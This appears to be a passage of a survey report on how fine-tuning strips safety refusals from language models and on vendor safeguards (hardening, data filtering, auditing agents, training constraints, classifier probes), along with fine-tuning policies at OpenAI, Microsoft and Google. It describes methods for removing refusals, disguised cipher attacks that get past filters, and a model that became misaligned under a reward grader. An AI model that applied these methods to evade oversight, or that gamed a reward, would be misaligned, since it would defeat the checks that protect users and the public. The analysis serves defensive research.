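where a larger $\lambda$ gives safety more weight. The theory bounds the safety gap by a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, plus terms that grow as the substitute data differ from the original in their requests or answers. It bounds the capability gap by $\lambda$ times a measure of how much the safety and task data disagree about the right answers to the same prompts. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore halves one term in the safety bound and doubles the capability bound. If the two datasets share no prompts, the capability bound is zero and safety need not cost the customer anything.

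That result depends on strong assumptions. Log-probabilities must be bounded, so the model can't give any relevant answer a probability close to zero. The model must also be flexible enough to give the ideal answers to both kinds of prompts, and training must find the best solution. Together these assumptions mostly rule out the interference between tasks that is central to the forgetting account. A real model shares its weights across all prompts, and a customer's training job may stop long before it reaches the best solution.

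The other strategy keeps the weights $\theta$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned weights $\theta_s$ and needs no safety data. The guarantee is

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L_s\,\varepsilon,$$

provided that the safety loss changes by no more than $L_s$ per unit of distance in that neighbourhood. If $L_s$ is large, even a short move can do a lot of damage. For the customer's task, the theory guarantees an improvement of at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2L_f)$, where $g$ is the task gradient at the start and $L_f$ limits how sharply the task loss can curve. The proof only works if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\lVert g\rVert/L_f$, a condition missing from the theorem. Without it, the formula would promise the same improvement to a customer whose weights were hardly allowed to move.

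All four results are upper bounds on how bad the gaps can get under each strategy. None proves that fine-tuning must reduce safety or that a vendor can't have both safety and capability, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The experiments also have little to do with refusals. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and counted higher loss on Orca as lost safety. They found that substitute data more similar to Orca preserved safety better by this measure, and that keeping the weights close to their values before fine-tuning limited improvement on the task more than adding safety data did.

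Loss on safety data may also be a poor measure of protection if alignment is shallow. When the chance of a refusal opening falls from 98% to 5%, the total loss on a refusal rises by about 3.0. One of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals was 325 tokens long, so its average loss per token would rise by only 0.009. A vendor that watched the average could easily miss that the model had almost stopped refusing.

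### Telling the accounts apart

Forgetting predicts unintended loss of safety training whenever harmless data change weights that refusals depend on, and elasticity predicts it for any small new dataset. Shallow alignment alone predicts only that deliberately removing the protections will take little training. It explains why a small change is enough, but not, in any obvious way, why training on a file of ticket labels would cause that change. To explain unintended loss, it also has to assume that training on harmless answers with unfamiliar openings disturbs refusals.

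One could test that claim by fine-tuning a model on harmless answers that begin like its own but then differ. If changed openings cause the damage, the model should keep refusing harmful requests. A steady decline in refusals would instead suggest forgetting. The warm-up result supports the first explanation, since hundreds of updates on harmless data did little damage when the first few were small. Fraser and colleagues' experiment with self-written answers also supports it, but those answers matched the model's usual output throughout, not just at the start.

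To separate elasticity from ordinary forgetting, researchers would need to test whether fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained behaviour. They could give two models the same safety training but include many more refusals in the pretraining text of one. Elasticity predicts that this model would still refuse more than the other after harmless fine-tuning, because its pretrained behaviour is safer. Forgetting alone gives no reason to expect a return to pretrained behaviour. A simple return already fails to explain what happens when safety training is removed deliberately, since harmful fine-tuning took Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.9%, well above the base model's 68.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because base models are worse at following instructions, but harmful examples clearly teach compliance as well as weakening refusals.

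### The limits of theory for a hosted service

These theories concern a model's weights, but a customer of a hosted service also has to get past the vendor's external safeguards. Suppose a fine-tuned model would answer 86% of harmful requests, and an output classifier blocks 95% of those answers. The customer then receives answers to only about 4% of the requests, or to none if the vendor rejects the training job. The theories help predict the 86% but not the 95%, which depends on what the classifier can recognize and how often a customer can try again before losing the account.

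Outsiders can't easily check the theories on hosted models either. The word-by-word comparison needs the base model's probabilities, and OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4.1. Most of the evidence on shallow alignment comes from small Llama and Gemma models that refuse in stock phrases. OpenAI's models since GPT-5 have been trained to leave out operational detail, which they must do in the middle of an answer, so their protections probably don't depend only on the opening words. That might make the protections more durable, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still overcame those of the recovery-trained Llama model.

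## Tests of safeguards for fine-tuning

A vendor can protect a model that customers fine-tune by hardening it before they train it, screening the data they upload, constraining the training, testing the tuned model before serving it, and monitoring its use. Only hardening also works for an open-weight model, because the vendor cannot control the model after releasing it.

### Hardening before release

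Hardening adjusts the weights to make the refusals harder to remove through later training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such defences into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but ties that learning to a collapse in general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

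Many of these defences rehearse the attack. During safety training, the developer simulates a short bout of harmful fine-tuning, which would turn the weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$, and adds a penalty that depends on the result:

$$L_{\text{defence}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta').$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $R$. In an anchoring defence, $R$ is large if the simulated attack made the model harmful, while in a self-destruction defence it is large if the model is still useful after the attack. The simulated attack is short, often a single training step, and the formula does not limit what a longer attack can do.

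Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against longer fine-tuning. They built each defence separately into four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They used StrongREJECT to score the models' answers to 1,000 new harmful requests, and 600 questions from standard tests to measure general ability.

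All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. Most of the defences also did little to delay the increase. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

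The figure of "all 72" includes rises of any size, and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA, which trains refusals to survive small disturbances of the weights, kept Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. But VAA also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the defended version answered 42.5% of the ability questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version.

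In other runs the attacker got a damaged model. With VAA on Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. CTRAP, which is meant to cause this kind of collapse, was less effective on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

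Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with a single harmful dataset, and can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr against an even longer attack. But their main finding agrees with TamperBench, where attacks also overcame most of the specially defended models. It also fits earlier work they describe, in which changes as small as a new random seed or different training software overturned the claims for two defences, RepNoise and TAR.

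Even a short delay could help a vendor that hosts the model and limits the training. Hardening also doesn't require anyone to read the customer's data. However, it makes the model less capable for every customer, including those who never fine-tune.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach accepts that refusals are fragile and gives the model less dangerous knowledge to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged documents with suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of these documents and decided which to keep. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models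 did no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on such subjects. Most refusal training also holds up less well than filtering when customers fine-tune on harmless data.

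Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

The absolute amount of training was also small, at about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing time, and note that the research dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were fairly weak and had no chat training, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with a project.

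Filtering pretraining data doesn't seem to work for refusals. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on willingness to help. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw them can't easily produce it, whereas willingness doesn't depend on any particular document. If they are right, fine-tuning could still remove a filtered model's refusals, but the model would have less harmful knowledge to share. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure multiplies accuracy by compliance, so filtering would lower the score by reducing accuracy, but it wouldn't stop fine-tuning from raising compliance.

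Filters also miss things, and the documents that remain can still teach some of the unwanted subject. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi used the rejected documents to counteract this, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical 20% of the pretraining text and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical documents. In simplified form, that step is

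$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ is the strength of the suppression. Normal training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, and this step adds it to raise the loss.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on everything.

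| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression also damages neighbouring knowledge, biology most of all. In the smallest model, filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.49, and filtering with suppression raised it by 1.01. In the largest, the increases were 0.44 and 0.59, even though suppression hurt medical knowledge about as much as in the smallest model. The smaller effect on biology may be partly due to the gentler setting that Glarou and Jaggi used at the largest size ($c=3$ instead of 5). But they also varied $c$ at the three smaller sizes and found that larger models gained more resistance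 for the same loss of general ability. At every size, strengthening suppression beyond a certain point greatly reduced general ability and added hardly any resistance. Larger models may do better because they separate medical knowledge from other knowledge earlier in training.

The results of DETER and *Deep Ignorance* seem to conflict. Filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning in DETER but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The most likely reason is that they used different measures. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer the questions in *Deep Ignorance*. When Glarou and Jaggi tested their largest model on medical questions, suppression still outperformed ordinary filtering at the end of fine-tuning, but not a finer method that removes single words. Every model in DETER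 eventually reached the threshold, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the amount used to pretrain the largest one.

Neither method requires the vendor to keep the model's weights private, but both leave legitimate biologists and doctors with a model that knows less. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a vendor that hosts its model could partly make up for this by putting the missing knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

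### Screening the uploaded data

Vendors' moderation filters check training files for harmful examples and catch crude attempts to remove safeguards. But checking examples one at a time isn't enough, because the model learns from what they have in common. Almost every instruction in Alpaca would pass such a filter, yet training on it weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A hostile customer can do the same on purpose with data in which no single example is objectionable. A stricter filter wouldn't prevent this, and would mostly reject more of the honest customers who work in medicine or computer security.

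A vendor can instead have a model review the training file as a whole. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* on 13 jobs they had run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight used attack methods from the research literature, all of which had got past OpenAI's existing checks, and five were benign. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 read the training data and scored each job's risk from 0 to 10. At a threshold that flagged 1% of audits of benign jobs, it detected the attack in 23% of audits of adversarial jobs.

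Screening a fine-tuning file helps a little, but it sometimes can't reveal how the file will change a model. It also reduces privacy. A hospital or law firm may accept an automatic filter but object to an agent that studies its records and writes a report on them. Screening also works only if the vendor runs the training.

### Constraining the training

A vendor that runs the training can also change how the model learns from the file. The simplest way is to mix in examples of refusals, but Qi and colleagues found this only partly effective. *Antibody*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), gives suspicious examples less influence on the training.

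Its first stage takes place before any customer arrives. Let $L_{\text{harm}}$ be the model's loss on harmful answers, which is high in a model that refuses. Nguyen and colleagues define

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

This quantity is the most that a change to the model's weights, of length at most $\rho$, could reduce the loss on harmful answers. When it is small, that loss is nearly flat around the current weights, so a few harmful examples produce only weak gradients and change the model little. The vendor minimizes this quantity along with the usual safety loss.

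In the second stage, the customer's data arrive, and the model itself helps decide which examples to learn from. For each example, with prompt $x_i$ and target answer $y_i$, the method compares the probability of the target with that of a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much the example contributes to the update, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A safe model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. In a batch of three maths problems with $r=2$ and one harmful example with $r=-3$, with $\tau=1$, each maths problem gets a weight of about 33% and the harmful example gets about 0.2%, compared with 25% in ordinary training.

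This only works while the model still favours refusals, so Nguyen and colleagues add a third part to the first stage. They simulate a small harmful update and train the model to keep favouring refusals after it.

The tests used Llama-2-7B and 1,000 training examples, 80% of them school maths and 20% harmful. After ordinary training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of 699 test requests. The plateau alone cut this to 13.0%, adding the weights cut it to 4.4%, and adding the third part cut it to 1.2%. Accuracy on maths rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. Results were similar on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

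The method did much worse with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where the harmfulness rate was still 24.2%, compared with 39.5% after ordinary training. Those runs lasted 100 passes instead of 20, which may explain some of the difference. But general instructions are closer than maths problems to what many customers send. Protection also weakened when the learning rate was ten times the default, though this matters less on a hosted service, where the vendor can cap the rate.

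The larger problem is that the method assumes harmful examples are a minority. Nguyen and colleagues tested shares from 0% to 25%, and the rate never went above 1.3% on the maths task. But because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, if all four examples in the batch above were harmful and had the same score of −3, each would get 25%, just as in a batch of harmless ones. All the training pairs that Zhan and colleagues used on GPT-4 were harmful. With such data, the plateau would be the only protection left, and Zloczower and colleagues' results with Booster, which is closely related to that stage, give little reason to rely on it. The weights would probably also miss training data whose prompts are harmless, since a refusal is an unlikely reply to a harmless prompt.

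*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) constrains the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Heads often put a large share of their attention on a single word, typically the first. Liu and colleagues measure that share on harmful answers and on refusals, then add a penalty to the training loss for every head whose share is higher on harmful answers. When 10% of the training data was harmful, this cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness rate from 27.6% to 8.9% and left its accuracy on maths slightly better than after ordinary training. The method added three minutes to a training run of about eleven minutes.

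With no harmful training data, the harmfulness rate was 5.5%, compared with 15.1% after ordinary training on the same maths problems. This is some evidence that the penalty also helps with unintended loss of protections. But Liu and colleagues tested harmful shares only up to 20%, and at ten times their usual learning rate the harmfulness rate was 23.3%. Their explanation is less convincing than their results, because they report in one place that switching off the suspect attention heads makes the model less harmful and in another that it makes the model more harmful.

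Constraints of this kind let a vendor protect the model without anyone reading the customer's file. They work only if the vendor keeps the weights private, since an attacker who has downloaded the model can train it without them.

### Testing the tuned model before serving it

After training, the vendor can test the tuned model. A fixed list of harmful requests can miss a model that misbehaves only when a request takes the form it was trained on. Egler and colleagues therefore let their agent compare the tuned model with the original, choosing its questions based on what it had found in the training file. The table shows the percentage of audits of hostile fine-tuning jobs that raised an alarm, by what the agent could use and how many false alarms the vendor would accept.

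| Available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 330 harmful requests | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data, both models, and a list it could adapt | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole file and the ability to run code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The paper's headline figure, the 56.2% in the last row, depends heavily on a single audit. There were 160 audits of hostile jobs and 100 of innocent ones, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. To avoid it, the vendor would have to raise the threshold, and detection would drop from 90 audits to 10. The third row is a better guide to what the method can do because it hardly depends on the threshold. Repeating the audit also helped. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits that had used only the data and the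 two models, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms, up from 5.6% for a single audit.

Even a 1% false-positive rate could produce many false alarms for a busy service. If one job in 1,000 is hostile, then among 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only one alarm in 19 would be real. A vendor could send the flagged jobs to human reviewers, but it could hardly reject them all automatically.

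Some of the false alarms were partly correct. A model that Egler and colleagues had trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and training on Alpaca also weakens refusals. They counted these jobs as innocent because of the customer's purpose. A vendor could use such alarms to warn honest customers that fine-tuning may have unintentionally weakened refusals, though it would need to treat these customers differently from malicious ones.

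How much vendors test fine-tuned models depends partly on their policies. OpenAI's customer guides describe safety tests of tuned models before deployment. In April 2025, however, the company revised its framework for monitoring its own models for catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests protect the public only if the vendor can withhold a model that fails, which requires keeping the weights on the vendor's servers.

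### Classifiers and monitors in use

After deployment, a classifier can read each exchange and block the answer if it looks dangerous. Anthropic has published the most detailed recent figures. Its first system of this kind refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased compute use by 23%, which made it hard to use widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. A first check, called a probe, looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs very little compute because the model produces this activity anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier, which uses more compute and reads the answer together with the question.

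In a trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The false-alarm rate was at most that, since some of the flags may have been correct. The system needed a fortieth as much computation as an intermediate version that sent everything through one large classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, no tester found a single method that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

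The comparisons between versions are less certain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries, and two in the intermediate version over 226,000. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Experts outside the paid testing programme also broke a later two-stage version that didn't yet have the probes, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about fraud or harassment.

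More importantly, Cunningham and colleagues protected Anthropic's own models and didn't test models that customers had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes the internal activity that a probe reads, and could teach a model to write answers that a classifier doesn't recognize. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on a range of ordinary and hostile datasets, then training one probe on the internal activity of several of the resulting models.

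On seven sets of disguised harmful requests, the probe caught between 96.8% and 100%, including types of disguise that were not in its training data. OpenAI's moderation filter caught almost none. A separate strong model, instructed to look for disguised requests, caught everything in five of the sets but only 46% and 81% in the other two. Asking the tuned model to judge the requests itself worked fairly well, with a worst result of 87%, but a customer could train the model to give the wrong verdict. On the models with ordinary training, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

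These results are encouraging, partly because the probe carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. But they come from an open-weight model and from attackers who weren't trying to fool the probe, as Youstra and colleagues acknowledge. The probe also did poorly when its training data included only openly worded requests, so a vendor would have to keep adding new kinds of disguise to that data as they appear.

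Classifiers become more useful when a vendor also counts the alarms on each account. If a classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful exchange, and the vendor closes the account at the first alarm, the customer gets one harmful answer on average before losing access. In practice the vendor can't be that strict, because at Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, a company that sorts 10,000 support tickets a day would set off about five false alarms daily. The chances also aren't independent, because a customer who finds wording that gets past the classifier can reuse it. None of these studies tested account enforcement. Account enforcement also requires the vendor to keep records of what customers and their users write, which intrudes on privacy more than any other safeguard here.

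### Several layers on one hosted model

A vendor that keeps the weights can use all five kinds of safeguard at once, and some work where others fail. *Antibody* does not defend well against a file that is entirely harmful, but such a file is the easiest for a screen to reject. An audit before deployment may miss a model that misbehaves only under unusual conditions, but a probe could still catch it when someone creates those conditions.

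Multiplying the miss rates of an audit and a classifier is valid only if the two fail independently. In that case, if the audit misses half of all hostile jobs and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers, only 2.5% of harmful answers would get past both. But a customer whose data are hard for an auditing agent to interpret may well get answers that are hard for a classifier to interpret too, and in the worst case the combined miss rate is 5%.

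Few published tests cover a full combination of safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking and got better protection against several attacks, but both methods work inside the model's weights. Egler and colleagues came closest to testing a whole service while preparing their study. All eight of their hostile fine-tuning jobs passed the checks that OpenAI had in place in 2025, and the tuned models then gave harmful answers. OpenAI's service didn't include the auditing agent or, as far as is publicly known, a constraint like *Antibody*, so the result doesn't show that a stronger combination would fail.

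A hosted service also lets the vendor respond if a new method gets past every layer, by withdrawing the affected models, rerunning its audits on old jobs and retraining its classifiers. The hardened models in Zloczower and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to withstand every later attack with the defence they had at release.

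## What deployed services and open-weight releases show

How strong a vendor's safeguards must be depends on which models customers can fine-tune and who those customers are. Both changed several times at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026.

### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, five months after it released GPT-4. Developers could upload a file and start a job without dealing with anyone at the company. OpenAI reported in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. Only a limited group could fine-tune GPT-4, including the red-teamers who removed its protections in 2023.

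In August 2024, OpenAI began letting developers on every paid tier fine-tune GPT-4o, then its main model. GPT-4o had been out for three months, and the version they could fine-tune was two weeks old. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the price as $25 per million training tokens, with a million tokens a day free for every organization until late September. At that price, the training run that Zhan and colleagues had priced at $63 on GPT-4 would have cost about $6.60, or nothing during the free offer.

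Most customers wanted OpenAI's fine-tuning service for ordinary reasons. Cosine, which makes a programming assistant, tuned GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work and got the best score at the time (43.8%) on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs. OpenAI promised to continuously run automated safety tests on tuned models and to monitor how customers used them.

The gap between OpenAI's newest models and the newest ones customers could tune then widened again. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which customers could tune, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It opened only the smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, to tuning, and only for reinforcement fine-tuning by organizations it had verified. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* describes o4-mini as the first of the company's reasoning models that customers could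 tune. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August but never added it to its own fine-tuning platform. In August 2026 OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, recommended GPT-5.6 for new work, but the newest models on the company's fine-tuning list were still those from April 2025, 16 months earlier.

### OpenAI's wind-down

By then OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

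Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the last day for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. By November, it had set January 14, 2027 as the last day for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions. A customer who starts a fine-tuning job on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the resulting model. OpenAI may make exceptions, because it sometimes provides dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

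OpenAI gave commercial reasons for winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI wrote that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and said that fewer uses therefore required fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety, and the wind-down is not evidence that OpenAI had found the loss of refusals unmanageable. It will still prevent customers from removing refusals, deliberately or accidentally, by fine-tuning models on OpenAI's self-serve platform.

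Some demand for fine-tuning remains. In a post that Sawers quotes, Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, wrote that a few companies with specialist teams were training models more than ever, while most others had moved to improving the prompts and tools around a model. OpenAI's notice covers only self-serve fine-tuning. In 2024 the company had a separate program in which its researchers helped customers build custom models.

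### What other vendors offer

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, has gone further than OpenAI did by offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. Microsoft (2026) announced that the service moved from preview to general availability in May 2026, but customers need approval to use it. In its June documentation, Microsoft describes access as invitation-only and specifies the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

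The announcement calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the scores come from the customer's grader and don't require human ratings. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to limit what an answer contains, but a grader that gives points only for complete technical answers, for example, would not reward the model for leaving out dangerous detail. Nobody has published a test of what such training does to GPT-5. In open-weight models, training with a sensible grader did little damage, while OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when the grader rewarded inaccurate answers.

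Microsoft has also kept older models open to fine-tuning for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), the company extended training on both models for current customers and reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their tuned versions. A model can therefore remain in use on one platform after its developer has withdrawn it from another, and a different company is then responsible for checking the results.

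In December 2025, Google Cloud offered supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and two 2.0 models. The list included a very capable model, 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3, which Google had released the month before. A customer could send up to 10 million text examples for 2.5 Flash, far more than a person could read. Google also advised customers to switch off the model's "thinking", or set it as low as possible, because tuning teaches the model to answer without this step. If a model's caution depends partly on reasoning about a request first, that setting could weaken its protections regardless of what the customer's data contains.

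Sawers reported in May 2026 that Amazon's Bedrock service still let enterprise customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude models, but did not say which ones.

Microsoft promotes tuning more actively than any other vendor, using its own MAI models. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced the service on June 2 as a private preview in which the company's engineers work with the customer. By December, Microsoft was advertising customers' results. In Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, AT&T reports that its tuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network, at a fiftieth of the cost. Optimizely raised a Microsoft model's score on a code-writing test from 66.1 to 83.6. These are customers' own tests, and Microsoft chose them for a sales page, but they suggest that OpenAI's reasoning about prompts doesn't hold for every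 task, and that a cheap tuned model can still beat a stronger one on narrow, repetitive work.

Microsoft also plans to license the weights of its MAI models, at first only to customers of what it calls Frontier Company engagements. If customers hold those weights, Microsoft would lose most of the external safeguards that a hosted service allows.

| Vendor and date | Models open to tuning | Who can start a job |
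|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o for images | Recent users of tuned models, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | GPT-5, with a grader | Invited customers |
| Microsoft, December 2026 | Its own MAI models, including Code 2 Flash | Business customers |
| Google, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models, up to 2.5 Pro | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Claude models from Anthropic | Enterprise customers |

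The public offers don't include OpenAI's current flagship, and Google's list ended one generation before its own flagship. Only Microsoft clearly lets customers tune its newest models, and its models have not been the strongest available. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) puts MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model whose successor Microsoft had added to Foundry a month earlier. The Code 2 models came later and may be closer to the strongest available, since AT&T credits the larger one with "frontier performance" on complex work.

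Fine-tuning access has also become more selective. In August 2024, any paying developer could fine-tune OpenAI's main model. By December 2026, the newest OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune was 16 months behind the latest, and access was by invitation only.

### The record of misuse

The experiments on hosted models were not designed to show whether any customer had removed a model's protections and then hurt someone. Vendors' reports on the abuse they detect and public databases of AI incidents are the natural places to look for such cases, but finding none there would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

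A vendor can report only the misuse it detects. All eight hostile jobs in Egler and colleagues' study passed the checks that OpenAI had in 2025, and they would presumably have looked like ordinary business if a criminal had submitted them. Outsiders have even less information, because OpenAI shows safety test results to the customer who submitted the job, and customers' data and tuned models are private. The 2024 announcement of GPT-4o fine-tuning describes the monitoring but gives no figures for models stopped or accounts closed.

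Harm that happens elsewhere is hard to trace to a fine-tuned model. Someone who finds a fraudulent email can seldom tell which model wrote it, and can't tell from the text whether a customer had fine-tuned that model. Unintended loss of protections is even harder to spot. If a school's tutoring chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice, the school will probably just record a bad answer. To attribute the answer to fine-tuning, someone would have to put the same question to the original model under the same system prompt, and few schools would think to do that.

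A simple calculation shows how little silence can prove. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at any records, that someone has seriously misused a tuned hosted model, and let $r$ be the chance that such misuse would have become public. If no case turns up, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%, and the vendor has a 50% chance of noticing misuse and, if it does, a 40% chance of publishing enough detail to identify a tuned model. Then $r$ is 20%, and a lack of public reports lowers the probability of misuse only from 50% to 44%. If $r$ were 90%, the probability would fall to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends almost entirely on $r$, which nobody outside the vendors can estimate well.

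The value of $r$ also depends on the harm. Investigators would look very hard for the source of a biological attack, so the absence of such a case is more informative than the absence of reports about fraud or harassment. But there are many tuned models. If hostile customers had owned one in 10,000 of the first 200,000, they would have had 20 models.

A count of blocked fine-tuning jobs, if published, could overstate hostile intent because some of the jobs would belong to researchers. OpenAI's check blocked every job that Bowen and colleagues ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with their harmful datasets, and a table of statistics would not distinguish those jobs from real attempts at misuse. The count would also leave out malicious users whose jobs passed the check.

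### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can try to find out how much harm a fine-tuned model could do, rather than wait for incidents. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were public, so it had to judge the risk in advance.

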